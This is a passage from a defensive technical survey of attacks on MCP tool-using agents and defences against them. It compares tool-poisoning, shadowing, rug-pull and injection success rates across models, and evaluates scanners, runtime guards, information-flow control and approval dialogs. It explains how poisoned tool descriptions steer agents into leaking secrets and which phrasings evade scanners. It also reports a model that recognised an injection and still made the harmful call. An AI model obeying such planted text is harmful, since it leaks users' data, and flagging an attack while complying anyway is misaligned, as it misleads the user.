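Without approvals, FLOWSH completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data, but just 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data. Information-flow control therefore interferes much more with a developer's work on strangers' reports, where they need it most, than with work on their own files.

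PRUDENTIA, from *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), is designed to reduce that drawback by giving the main model information about the labels and policies, so the model can avoid steps that would cause later ones to be blocked. The user can also vouch for a piece of untrusted data or approve a single call.

Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents and wrote computer-checked proofs that its label tracking works as intended. An agent written in the language resisted all but two of 1,296 attack runs on the banking tasks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without its checks.

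### Labels on MCP

MCP has no standard labels, but its messages have a metadata field that can carry them. Microsoft has worked with GitHub to add labels to the results of GitHub's MCP server. Content from public repositories is labelled "public" and "untrusted", and content from private ones is labelled "private" and "trusted". A host could use these labels to stop the attack Invariant Labs demonstrated, by preventing an agent that has read both kinds of content from posting in public.

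The server only supplies the labels; a separate service enforces the rules, according to the documentation of the server's labelling package, pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026). An experimental feature in GitHub's Copilot CLI enforces them for some of the GitHub server's tools, but not yet for other MCP servers. For those, Microsoft has released a gateway, a program that sits between the host and its servers and adds the labels. To use it, someone has to describe each tool's output, write a function that labels it and choose a policy. For the developer's four servers, that would take at least a few hours, and more whenever a tool changed.

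Microsoft suggests that the gateway could instead infer labels and policies from tool annotations, such as the one that marks a tool as read-only. This would save work with servers that annotate their tools accurately, but a hostile calculator server could supply false annotations to get a looser policy.

### Wrong labels and missing checks

The rules depend on accurate labels. Microsoft's Agent Framework treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so one forgotten tool can let hostile text in or private data out. GitHub's labels can also be wrong, because a private repository may contain text from an outsider. If a company turns customers' emails into private tickets, as in the attack on Jira users, a label based on where the ticket is stored would mark an attacker's email as trusted.

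Tool poisoning exposes a larger gap, because Costa and colleagues and Kim and colleagues all assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy. FIDES labels the list of tools as trusted and public, which is reasonable for a company's own tools but not for a calculator from a public registry. If the calculator's poisoned definition led the model to email a contract to a stranger, FIDES would still treat the context as trusted, and the looser policy would allow the email. The host could prevent this by labelling third-party definitions untrusted or by always enforcing the confidentiality rule, but either change would mean more requests for approval.

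Labels can also miss indirect leaks. Garby and colleagues found one in CaMeL, in which a program sets a public variable to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" only if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program never changes the variable, so its label stays "public" even though its value reveals the secret. A second leak arises because CaMeL retries failed programs, and each blocked attempt can reveal one more bit. To use either leak, an attacker would have to influence the program, which is difficult if the main model receives only the user's request and tool definitions that are not malicious. FIDES is not designed to prevent indirect leaks, because doing so would block too many ordinary tasks.

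Some data can leave without passing the check. By default, FIDES checks tool calls but not replies to the user, so a reply could carry stolen data in an image address. Microsoft recommends treating such links as public channels. The host also can't monitor what a server does with the data it receives. The counterfeit postmark-mcp package added its blind copy after the model had made a legitimate call, and information-flow control in the host would have approved that call.

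### Harm that needs no exit

An attacker who wants to destroy data doesn't need to get it out. Injected text could make the agent delete the developer's contracts, and neither an allow-list nor the confidentiality rule would prevent that. In Kim and colleagues' tests, all three successful attacks on the allow-list sandbox overwrote a settings file on the user's computer.

The integrity rule covers this kind of harm if the policy marks deletion as consequential. Information-flow control therefore protects against more than theft, but a host that only checks outgoing data still needs to control how hostile text gets in. Even the integrity rule can't stop a hostile email from making the quarantined model return a false or empty summary.

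Overloading a server is another harm in which no data leaves. An agent might ask an image server for thousands of large pictures, by mistake or because of an attack, and slow it down for everyone. *AEGIS* (Priya, Taylor and Araujo, 2026) addresses this with an MCP gateway that limits the size of individual requests. A language model first works out which arguments of each tool control quantity, duration or quality, since one server may call its limit "count" and another "maxResults". Load tests then determine how high each value can go before errors become too frequent, and the gateway rejects requests above that level. AEGIS does not track where data came from or who may read it, so it would let through a small email containing a contract.

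## Which attacks succeed most often in tests?

The value of a defence depends partly on how often the attack it stops would otherwise succeed. The broadest measurement comes from a study Shaikh and Montaruli published in November 2026. Between 22 and 24 July, they ran 45 attack scenarios on every pairing of 12 agent frameworks and 18 models, for a total of 9,720 runs. One of the 12 was OpenAI's plain interface, included to see how models behave without a framework.

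Shaikh and Montaruli let the tools run and checked whether data was stolen, which MCPTox did not do. In each run, the agent had access to two servers. The honest server could read and write files and send web requests, so it combined the roles of the file and mail servers in the example deployment. The hostile server took the calculator's place and supplied the attack, usually in a tool description. A shared folder held a planted secret, and a decoy web server stood in for the attacker's machine and logged every request it received.

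The user's request was always harmless. Software marked a run "vulnerable" if the decoy received a request, or if the agent opened the planted file or made a tool call containing the decoy's address or the secret. Of the runs with a verdict, 22.9% were vulnerable (2,113 of 9,215). Another 505 runs produced no verdict. A repeat of the whole experiment came within 0.1 percentage points of the same rate, although 6.5% of the individual outcomes changed.

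### The model matters more than the framework

The average conceals a very large difference between models. These are ten of the 18:

| Model | Vulnerable runs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 of 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 of 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 of 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 of 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 of 530 | 14.5% |
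| Mistral Large 2 | 114 of 527 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 of 533 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 233 of 529 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 of 493 | 49.7% |

The overall 22.9% therefore depends on which models were tested. Fable 5's rate excludes about 70 runs in which its provider's content filter refused the request before the model produced anything. Counting those runs as successful attacks would raise the rate to 13.5%, but an attack can hardly steal data if the request never reaches the model.

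Nine of the 12 frameworks had rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Shaikh and Montaruli read the frameworks' code and found none that deliberately checks tool descriptions for hostile text. The other three frameworks fell outside that range by accident. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6% because it rejects duplicate tool names. AG2's was 4.6% because it rarely completed the outgoing calls that the models wrote. The models still followed the hostile text, so changing how AG2 runs tools could bring the attacks back.

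The third exception, smolagents, had the highest rate, at 34.4%. It shows the model its tools as Python code, while most frameworks use structured definitions. Shaikh and Montaruli suggest that models' safety training, which uses structured definitions, carries over poorly to code.

The choice among the other nine can still matter for a particular model. Llama 4 Maverick's rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across them, and the median model's rate varied by 10.2 points. These differences largely cancel out in the averages.

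### How many attacks stole something?

"Vulnerable" covers outcomes of very different severity:

| Strongest evidence in the run | Runs | Share of vulnerable runs | Share of all runs with a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decoy received the secret | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| The decoy received a request without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| The agent made a suspicious call, but nothing reached the decoy | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |

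Verified theft occurred in fewer than 3% of runs. This figure underestimates the danger because the experiment made some thefts impossible to verify. In 1,067 of the 1,371 runs in the last row, the agent called one of the hostile server's own tools, which recorded the call and returned a placeholder without contacting the decoy. A real attacker would have received whatever the call's arguments contained, as happened with Invariant Labs' calculator.

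The 22.9% is too high as a theft rate, since many of those calls may have carried only the decoy's address. In another 290 runs, the agent opened the planted file and sent nothing. Shaikh and Montaruli did not run the same tasks without poisoning, so we don't know how often an agent would have opened that file anyway. The share of runs that would have leaked the secret to a real attacker is between 2.8% and 22.9%, and the published results don't allow a closer estimate.

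Han (2026), in *Weighing the Envelope*, objects to single success rates for a related reason. An attack can fail because the model refuses it or because the model complies and the host blocks the call, and a single rate may not distinguish the two. Han therefore counts refusals, partial successes, blocked calls and complete successes separately. In one experiment, the user's task required a malicious tool, and Han added a warning telling the model to inspect the tool's code first. Complete successes fell sharply, but 76.1% of the runs still leaked data locally.

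### Rates by type of attack

Three other studies give rates for several kinds of attack on MCP:

- Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *MCPSECBENCH*, tested 17 attacks on three products, with 15 runs of each. The products were Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's platform with GPT-4.1, and Cursor with its default settings.
- Zhang tested 12 attacks on ten models from 2024 and 2025, among them GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Software checked afterwards whether the attack had changed anything in the agent's workspace.
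- Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *COPEX*, tested 25 attacks on nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and kept everything around the model the same.

None of the four studies includes Claude Fable 5.2 or a GPT-6 model. The table gives the studies' success rates for five of the attack names. The three figures from Yang and colleagues are for Claude Desktop, OpenAI and Cursor, in that order.

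| Attack | Shaikh and Montaruli | Yang and colleagues | Zhang | Birhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | 27.2% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 20.2% | 26.7% |
| Tool shadowing | 13.9% | 20.0%, 53.3%, 6.7% | – | 0.7% |
| Rug pull | No separate rate | 93.3%, 73.3%, 93.3% | – | 56.3% |
| Tool-result injection | No separate rate | 33.3%, 0%, 26.7% | 20.0% to 45.7% | 53.3% and 61.5% |
| Confused deputy | 25.7% | – | – | – |

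Shaikh and Montaruli tested rug pulls and tool-result injection, but their results by class have no row for either. The 14 rows they give account for all 2,113 vulnerable runs, so they must have counted these scenarios under other names.

In their "confused deputy" scenarios, the deputy is the model, and the hostile text is somewhere other than a tool description. The 25.7% therefore doesn't apply to the OAuth proxy attack, which involves no model. Yang and colleagues and Birhan and colleagues both tested an attack called "confused AI", in which the text misrepresents what a tool does, for example by presenting a file-reading tool as one that multiplies numbers. That attack is too different to belong in the same row.

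Shaikh and Montaruli found the highest success rate of any class, 51.9%, for "parameter binding", which targets the arguments of a tool call. This class had 208 runs, so it can have contained only one scenario. Tool poisoning covered 26 scenarios, and its success rates varied widely. Descriptions with instructions in Chinese or German, presented as a compliance requirement, succeeded in 66.0% of runs. Instructions hidden in invisible characters failed in all 209 runs.

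### Why the rates cannot be ranked together

The studies use the same names for different attacks, so the table is not sound evidence that rug pulls are the most dangerous attack or that Claude Desktop is less safe than the models Zhang tested.

In COPEX, "tool poisoning" means that a tool returns false validation results to get past a security check. Two other COPEX attacks are closer to the narrow meaning because they work through tool descriptions. One changes the user's arguments and succeeded in 43.0% of trials, and the other adds unnecessary calls and succeeded in 51.9%. Yang and colleagues use "tool poisoning" for any compromised tool that has unauthorised effects or returns wrong output. Only Zhang's 20.2% and most of Shaikh and Montaruli's scenarios measure roughly the same thing.

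The low figures for shadowing have similar problems. COPEX's 0.7% is for hostile tools that stand in for legitimate ones, which is closer to a name collision than to Invariant Labs' email experiment. Yang and colleagues attribute Cursor's 6.7% to a limit on repeated tool calls within one turn, yet their results count the other 93.3% as refusals. Poisoning succeeded more often than shadowing in all three studies that measured both, but that ordering is weak evidence because the automated shadowing attacks by Li and colleagues did far better against one model.

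An attack may also fail for reasons unrelated to the model's resistance. In MCPSecBench, tool-result injection had a 0% success rate on OpenAI's platform, but the model tried to follow the hostile instructions every time and failed only because a file path was wrong. On a computer with the right file, the success rate might have been 100%.

Some of the highest success rates are for attacks that leak only minor information. "Data exfiltration" succeeded in every MCPSecBench run, but the data was a list of the agent's available tools, and the user had prompted the agent to fill in that list. Zhang's most successful attack, at 76.5%, gives a tool an argument it doesn't need, such as the name of the language model.

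Success rates also depend on how attacks are scored. Birhan and colleagues scored six attacks using both fixed rules and a language model. The average success rate was 76.7% under the rules and 83.3% under the language model, and the gap for Grok 4.3 was 13.3 percentage points. A second language model scored the same trials and agreed with the first on 84.2% of them.

These differences lead to contradictory results for the same model. Attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded 12.4% of the time in Shaikh and Montaruli's study and 67.5% of the time in COPEX. DeepSeek-R1 was among the most vulnerable models in MCPTox but among the most resistant in Shaikh and Montaruli's study, at 3.6%. It may have struggled to use tools through the frameworks, but Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how well each model performed without an attack. Success rates are useful for comparing models or attacks only within one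 study, and only if the scenarios are comparable.

### Are stronger models safer?

MCPTox and Zhang's benchmark both found that more capable models are more vulnerable. Zhang's explanation is that an attack also requires tool calls, so an agent that uses tools badly will fail at the attacker's task as well as the user's. Llama 3.1 8B completed 34% of user tasks while under attack, and 20% of the attacks on it succeeded. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the figures were 86% and 61%. Across all ten models, the correlation between the two rates is about 0.8.

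GPT-5 does not fit the pattern. It completed 84% of user tasks, but only 37% of attacks on it succeeded, compared with 59% for the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. Its resistance also depended on where the hostile text was. It obeyed tool results disguised as user messages in only 0.3% of cases but followed poisoned descriptions in 48.9%, so its training had evidently covered the first route much better than the second.

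Newer studies mostly contradict the claim that capability makes models less safe, but they don't establish that it makes them safer. Shaikh and Montaruli found attack success rates below 2% for the three newest Anthropic models they tested and between 12% and 15% for the two older ones. For Mistral's models, the rate rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for its successor. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injection through outside data, the rate was 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the small GPT-5 Nano.

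*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which analyses a large public competition, compares how often attacks succeeded against each model with that model's score on a test of scientific knowledge. Attacks succeeded slightly less often against models with higher scores (correlation −0.31), but with so few models this could easily be chance (p = 0.3).

Reasoning made the Qwen3 models more vulnerable in MCPTox, but it helped in *CAVEAT* (2026), a benchmark that steers shopping agents towards bad purchases. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best purchase in 51.7% of cases at low reasoning effort and 90.0% at high effort. This is only indirect evidence about MCP attacks, since resisting a sales trick differs from resisting an instruction in a tool definition.

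The findings are compatible if training determines how often a model attempts what an attack tells it to do, and capability determines how often it succeeds. Some attacks on the weakest models in Zhang's test failed because the models could not carry them out, but that weakness would also make them less useful as agents. Shaikh and Montaruli attribute most of the variation to how much each company invests in safety training, which is plausible, though they did not measure the investment. When choosing a model, its maker's record against recent attacks is a better guide than the model's size or general ability.

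Low rates still call for some caution, because Shaikh and Montaruli built their scenarios from published techniques that a model may have seen in training. A model can do much worse against attacks tailored to it, as the adaptive tests on Claude Opus 5 showed.

Models that recognise an attack also don't always resist it. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. Claude Sonnet 5 was vulnerable in only ten runs, but in four of them it correctly described the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway. A user who saw the warning might reasonably assume that the agent had stopped.

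### When the grader knows which runs are attacks

A faulty grading rule can count ordinary behaviour as a successful attack. In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) audited their own earlier experiment, which had appeared to show that agents combined tools harmfully only when the tool definitions were poisoned.

The fault was in the grading software, which received a flag showing whether the definitions were poisoned. If the flag was on, the software recorded "attack success" whenever the agent used two tools. Suppose the developer's agent read an issue report and emailed the total, exactly as the developer had asked. The grader would have recorded a success for the user if the definitions were clean, but for the attacker if they were poisoned.

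Ahmed and Abbas wrote a new grader based only on what the agent did and what the user had authorised. Of 70 requests that the old grader had labelled as successful or attempted attacks, 58 were normal completions of the user's task. Three verified transfers of protected data and one message to an unauthorised recipient remained after the audit, all from the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B.

The experiment's 10,200 recorded runs also came from only 180 distinct requests. The models ran with randomness turned off, so each repeat gave the same output. For 84 of the 180 requests, including all 45 to Mistral-7B, the output wasn't in the format the grader needed. Counting those as resisted attacks would have made Mistral-7B look perfectly safe. The planned defences never reached the models.

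Ahmed and Abbas propose checking the grader by changing the label from "poisoned" to "clean" while keeping the record of the agent's behaviour the same. If the verdict changes, the grader is measuring the label. Their original software tests had missed the problem because one of the tests contained the same mistaken assumption.

Shaikh and Montaruli's rule is less exposed to this fault, because it looks for an address and a secret that have no place in the user's task. They also checked 1,259 transcripts by hand. The lesson about repeats applies more to the other studies. A rate of 100% over 15 runs in MCPSecBench can mean that one well-chosen attack worked every time. COPEX runs five variants of each attack three times with randomness set to zero, so its 15 trials per model and attack contain at most five different tests. In *INFUSE*, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate is 3.2% only because a spending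 limit cut its runs short.

### Attacks that no model can refuse

Some attacks succeeded against every model because they did not depend on the model. Yang and colleagues installed a vulnerable version of mcp-remote, and the attack on it worked in every run on all three products. Birhan and colleagues measured a 100% success rate against a vulnerable client with all nine models. These rates reflect only the researchers' use of vulnerable software, so the same tests should give 0% with a corrected version.

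Both studies also report a 100% success rate for DNS rebinding. In this attack, a malicious web page changes the address that its domain name points to, so that the user's browser sends requests to an MCP server on the user's own computer. Success depends on how the server checks incoming requests. Interception of network traffic succeeded in every MCPSecBench run but in only 25.2% of COPEX trials. This difference reflects the two test networks more than the models.

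Supply-chain compromise is hard to express as a success rate for the same reason. The counterfeit postmark-mcp package copied emails regardless of which model wrote them, so its reach depended on how many people installed it. The OAuth proxy attack doesn't depend on a model's choice either. Surveys of deployed servers (such as the one by Zhou and colleagues), installation counts, and the time users take to update are more informative about these risks.

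Rug pulls fall partly into this group. A test can measure how a model responds after a tool has changed, which is what the 56.3% in COPEX describes. But whether the changed definition reaches the model depends on whether the host pins the approved one.

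## How well do scanners, runtime guards and user approval work?

Scanners, runtime guards and approval dialogs rely on software or a person to judge whether a piece of text or an action is harmful, whereas pinning and information-flow control enforce fixed rules. Judging case by case lets scanners, guards and dialogs cover several kinds of attack at once, but they can miss attacks, and they can raise false alarms that lead people to ignore the real ones.

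### What a scanner examines

A scanner inspects a server before the agent uses it, usually by requesting the tool list and reading the definitions. Pattern matching compares the definitions with a list of suspicious phrases and formats, such as the path to a private key. It is fast and gives the same answer every time, but it only finds wording that someone anticipated. Model-based review uses a language model to judge whether a definition looks malicious. This can catch new wording, but it is slower and less consistent, and the reviewing model is exposed to the hostile text.

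According to Zhao and colleagues, Invariant Labs' MCP-Scan uses pattern matching and analyses how data could flow between tools. Cisco's *MCP Scanner* can use pattern rules, a language model as judge, and an online inspection service, separately or together. It can also examine a server's source code. Cisco argues that scanning code alone is not enough because threats can hide in definitions and in how tools interact.

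Either scanner could check the calculator's definition before the developer connects it, but a check at installation cannot cover an issue report that a stranger posts a week later. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) ran into the same limit when it tested Cisco's pattern rules. The test covered 1,907 sessions with an MCP tool list and left out another 2,068, which involved other routes such as files, web pages and memory, because they had no MCP server to scan.

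Descriptions can also cause a scanner to flag honest tools. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) traces false alarms by Cisco's scanner to the scanner's model judge, which labelled tools unsafe because their descriptions mentioned powerful functions. The developer's file server could trigger such an alarm just by stating accurately that it reads private documents. Cisco's scanner also missed at least 63.8% of the vulnerable cases in that test. However, the test covered coding flaws in servers, not tool poisoning, and *VIPER-MCP* presents a competing tool.

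Dedicated code analysers make mistakes too. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) describes one called SCAN-MCP, and sandbox tests confirmed 124 of its 150 reports.

### Which attacks the scanners caught

Shaikh and Montaruli wrote their own pattern scanner and ran it on the 45 attack scenarios from their study and on 125 honest tool descriptions from ten public servers. The scanner rejected a scenario if it flagged at least one description in it.

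| Check | Attack scenarios rejected | Honest descriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions that mention a tool or web address | 20 of 45 | 6 of 125 |
| Encoded text | 0 of 45 | 1 of 125 |
| More than 500 characters | 2 of 45 | 3 of 125 |
| Any of the three | 20 of 45 (44.4%) | 9 of 125 (7.2%) |

The first check accounted for every detection, so dropping the other two would have cut the false alarms in this test from nine to six without losing any detections.

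The scanner's 44.4% detection rate understates how well it detects attacks in descriptions, because only 26 of the 45 scenarios target the description field. Shaikh and Montaruli do not list the 20 scenarios the scanner caught. If all 20 target that field, the scanner caught 77% of the 26. The true share may be lower because some of the other scenarios also put text in a description. The scanner missed some poisoned descriptions, including ones phrased as a policy or written in another language.

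The attacks the scanner missed included the two that had succeeded most often, foreign-language instructions and "parameter binding", and one that had never worked, instructions in invisible characters. The share of scenarios the scanner rejected is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it would prevent.

Zhao and colleagues tested scanners on a wider range of threats. They built a generator that assembled 120 malicious servers from ready-made parts, ten for each of 12 attack categories. They then ran MCP-Scan and AI-Infra-Guard on the servers. AI-Infra-Guard, made by the Chinese technology company Tencent, uses a language model to read a server's code and configuration.

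MCP-Scan flagged only four servers, all with poisoned tool descriptions. It missed the others mainly because their malicious parts were in places it does not examine. But it apparently also missed most of the ten servers built around poisoned tool metadata.

AI-Infra-Guard did better, especially with code:

| Malicious part of the server | Servers AI-Infra-Guard detected |
|---|---|
| Startup code | 10 of 10 |
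| Launch settings | 8 of 10 |
| Code inside a tool | 7 of 10 |
| Tool name, description or schema | 4 of 10 |
| Tool results | 2 of 10 |
| Server name or description | 0 of 10 |

Each scan took about ten minutes and cost about $0.50, and the results were unstable. The other scanner, MCP-Scan, has to launch a server to read its definitions, so any hostile startup code runs before the scan finishes. A developer should therefore scan an unknown local server inside a sandbox. All 120 servers in the test were malicious, so it could not measure a false-alarm rate for either scanner.

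### Why most alarms would be false

A false-alarm rate of 7.2% sounds tolerable, but poisoned tools are probably rare. Suppose that one tool in 1,000 is poisoned and that Shaikh and Montaruli's rates hold. In a registry of 100,000 tools:

- 100 tools are poisoned, and the scanner flags about 44 of them.
- 99,900 tools are honest, and the scanner flags about 7,193 of them.

The scanner would raise 44 real alarms and 7,193 false ones, so about 0.6% of its alarms would be real. A reviewer would have to investigate roughly 160 alarms to find one poisoned tool, and the scanner would still miss 56 of the 100.

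Scanner developers have more to gain from reducing false alarms than from improving detection. If the scanner caught every poisoned tool but its false-alarm rate stayed the same, only 1.4% of its alarms would be real. If it still caught 44.4% of poisoned tools but flagged only one harmless tool in 1,000, about 31% of its alarms would be real.

These figures are rough because the poisoning rate of one tool in 1,000 is an assumption, the false-alarm rate is based on nine descriptions, and the detection rate counts scenarios instead of tools. The result also depends heavily on which tools people scan. If a reviewer scanned only servers they already suspected, and one in ten tools on those servers was poisoned, about 41% of the alarms would be real.

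### MCP-Guard's three stages

A runtime guard works while the agent is running, so it can also examine calls and results. Some problems are visible only then. In *MCP Pitfall Lab*, Hao and Tan (2026) used static checks to look for four common weaknesses, such as arguments that accept any recipient. The checks had an F1 score of 0.727, which combines the share of weaknesses found with the share of reports that were correct. Two other weaknesses, data passing from one tool to another and text in an image influencing a later call, could be detected only from a record of the agent's actions.

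MCP-Guard is a proxy between the host and its servers. Xing, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *MCP-Guard*, describe three stages:

1. Pattern rules look for known signs of attack, such as database commands or the paths of sensitive files. A high-risk match stops the process immediately.
2. A small neural network, trained on examples of attacks, estimates the probability that the remaining text is malicious.
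3. A language model labels the text safe, unsafe or unsure. If it is unsure, the guard uses the estimate from the second stage.

The full dataset had 2,153 attacks and 3,105 honest tool descriptions, four-fifths of which went into training. The published percentages for the rest correspond to these counts:

| Method | Attacks caught, of 432 | False alarms, of 621 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
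| Stage 1 | 168 | 4 | 2 ms |
| Stage 2 | 404 | 14 | 55 ms |
| All three stages, with GPT-4o-mini | 430 | 40 | 506 ms |
| MCP-Scan, with GPT-4o-mini | 370 | 1 | 613 ms |

The third stage is of doubtful value. With GPT-4o-mini, the full system made 42 mistakes, as many as the second stage alone. It missed 26 fewer attacks but raised 26 more false alarms, and it took nine times as long. Across the eight language models Xing and colleagues tried, the full system averaged 89.6% accuracy, compared with 96.0% for the second stage.

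If one tool in 1,000 were poisoned, about 1.5% of the full system's alarms would be real. For MCP-Scan the figure would be about a third, but that estimate is unreliable because it is based on a single false alarm.

MCP-Scan detected 370 of 432 attacks in Xing and colleagues' test, compared with four of 120 in Zhao and colleagues' test. Xing and colleagues placed their attacks in tool fields, which MCP-Scan checks, while Zhao and colleagues put many of theirs in code. MCP-Guard had an advantage because it was trained on the same categories of attack that were used to test it. Its accuracy on harmless tool descriptions may not carry over to issue reports, because its first-stage rules search for the names of common system commands, which harmless bug reports often contain.

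### Checking the context with MCIP Guardian

MCIP Guardian examines the whole exchange because a message can be harmless by itself and still be wrong for the task. *MCIP* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2025) bases the tool on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. The theory describes each transfer of information by its sender, recipient, the person or thing the information concerns, the type of information, and the principle that justifies the transfer.

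In the example deployment, sending working hours from the issue report to the calculator fits the developer's request, but sending the calculator a contract from the file server does not. A guard that has access to the whole sequence of calls could detect the mismatch, even if the call that sends the contract contains no suspicious words.

Jing and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 13,830 synthetic records of such exchanges. On a benchmark of 2,218 conversations, it correctly judged 75.7% as safe or unsafe, compared with 67.4% for DeepSeek-R1, the best of the general models they tested. It identified the specific type of risk, or correctly found none, in 54.2% of cases. With tools absent from its training, that share fell to 41.6%, below DeepSeek-R1's 49.4%.

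MCIP Guardian misjudges a quarter of conversations, so it cannot safely block calls without further checks. Training lowered the model's score on a test of ordinary tool use by 6.25 percentage points, but that matters only if the same model runs the agent. The guard works without access to the agent's internals, but it needs another model to read each exchange, and the paper's main results do not include the delay this adds.

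### Tracing a decision with MindGuard

*MindGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the attention weights inside the agent's model to find which parts of the context influenced a tool call. These weights determine how much the model draws on each earlier piece of text as it writes the next one.

After the model writes a call, MindGuard filters out text that attracts attention regardless of its meaning. It then measures how strongly the user's request and each tool definition influenced the choice of tool and its arguments. For each tool that the model did not call, it computes a ratio:

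influence of the uncalled tool ÷ (influence of the user's request + influence of the called tool's definition)

Suppose the model is about to send an email to the wrong address. The calculator's definition has an influence of 0.5 on the choice of recipient, while the developer's request and the mail tool's definition have 0.2 each. The ratio of the calculator's influence to the other two combined is 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 1.25. With a threshold of 0.9, MindGuard would raise an alarm and name the calculator as the source.

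Wang and colleagues tested MindGuard on small open models, using attacks from MCPTox and ordinary tool calls from another dataset. With Qwen3-8b and a threshold of 0.9, it caught 62 of 68 successful attacks and raised no false alarms in 479 calls without poisoned definitions, though the true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.6%. Across all the models, it correctly identified the tool responsible for at least 95.5% of the attacks it detected. It added less than a second and needed no extra model calls.

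The paper's headline figure of 94% to 99% is average precision, which summarises performance across all possible thresholds. It is not the share of alarms that are real.

MindGuard could fill a gap in CaMeL, which assumes that tool definitions are trustworthy. If a poisoned definition puts an attacker's address into CaMeL's plan, CaMeL treats the address as the user's choice, but MindGuard could trace the address to the definition.

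But this kind of alarm detects only the influence of tools the model did not call. In Invariant Labs' calculator attack, it could flag the step that reads the private key, but not the later call that passes the key to the calculator. A hostile issue report wouldn't trigger it either, because the report is a tool result, not a tool definition. MindGuard also requires access to the model's attention, which companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI do not give their customers, so only a model's provider or someone who runs an open model could use it.

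Detectors generally miss more attacks once attackers can adapt to them, and the published results for all three guards come from fixed attacks.

A host's standing instructions to the model may offer some protection with very little effort. Zhao and colleagues found that a server with poisoned tool metadata succeeded against GPT-4o in every trial in a simple host, but never in Cursor. When they gave the simple host Cursor's instructions, the attack success rate fell to 6.7%. The instructions did not protect every model, since the attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 in every trial in Cursor.

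### What the user can judge

MCP relies heavily on the approval dialog that appears just before a call runs. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes human involvement and explicit consent as the centre of the protocol's security. When Shaikh and Montaruli reported a rug-pull problem to the maintainers of an MCP software kit, the maintainers rejected the report, saying the protection was "host-side review of tool calls".

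Even a dialog that shows every argument doesn't show what prompted the model to make the call. The Agno framework can ask for confirmation before a tool runs, but Shaikh and Montaruli point out that this checks the action and not the text that caused it. A request to read a contract looks the same whether it came from the developer or from a calculator tool's description.

The number of requests is also a problem, because people tend to pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, as with security warnings in web browsers. There is little evidence about MCP dialogs specifically, because Ameur et al. and Kim et al. counted approval requests without testing real users.

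Kim and colleagues' unrestricted agent needed 6.7 approvals per completed office task, so a developer who completed 20 tasks a day would see 134 requests. If one in 1,000 requests were hostile, the developer would typically approve about a week's worth of harmless ones before a hostile one appeared. With FLOWSH's 1.2 approvals per task, the daily total would be 24.

Approval prompts are most useful when they are rare and are about something the user can check. If the user asked the agent to write to a colleague, a dialog that prominently shows a stranger's address gives them a good chance of stopping the email. Showing the full launch command helps a user who understands it. Asking whether a calculator tool may add two numbers is almost useless, because the user will say yes every time.

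Hosts could therefore let routine calls through and ask the user for approval only when a fixed rule or a guard finds a conflict. The dialog could also show the reason for the conflict, for example that the recipient's address came from the calculator's description. The host would need data labels or a tracing method like MindGuard's to provide that explanation.

The host should also clearly show which server is asking the user a question. MCP's elicitation feature lets a server ask the user for more information during a task. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant-booking tool that offers a free meal and asks for a government ID number to claim it. A user accustomed to answering the host's security questions might answer this one too.

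## Which defences address which attacks, and who must apply them?

Scanners, guards and approval dialogs each help a little against many attacks, while most fixed rules work better but against fewer attacks. The table compares ten defences. "Prevents" means the defence, if set up properly, stops the usual form of the attack. "Limits" means it makes the attack less likely to succeed or reduces the damage, and a dash means it does nothing useful. The confused-deputy column covers only the OAuth proxy attack, because the other columns already cover models tricked by hostile text.

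| Defence | Tool poisoning | Tool shadowing | Rug pull | Supply-chain compromise | Tool-result injection | Confused deputy | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition scanning | Limits | Limits | Limits | – | – | – | – |
| Pinning and signing | – | – | Prevents | Limits | – | – | – |
| Server separation | Limits | Prevents | Limits | – | Limits | – | Limits |
| Registry vetting | Limits | Limits | – | Limits | – | – | – |
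| Sandboxing | Limits | – | Limits | Limits | – | – | Limits |
| OAuth rules | – | – | – | – | Limits | Prevents | Limits |
| Runtime guards | Limits | Limits | Limits | – | Limits | – | Limits |
| User approval | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | – | Limits |
| Model resistance | Limits | Limits | Limits | – | Limits | – | Limits |
| Information-flow and network control | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Prevents | – | Limits |

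Only four of the 70 cells say "prevents", each in a different row. No single defence prevents tool poisoning, supply-chain compromise or exfiltration.

### Cells a reader might dispute

All known rug pulls changed something that a host could have recorded and pinned, such as a tool definition, a package version or a launch command. The main case that pinning would miss is a remote server that changes its code but keeps its tool definition.

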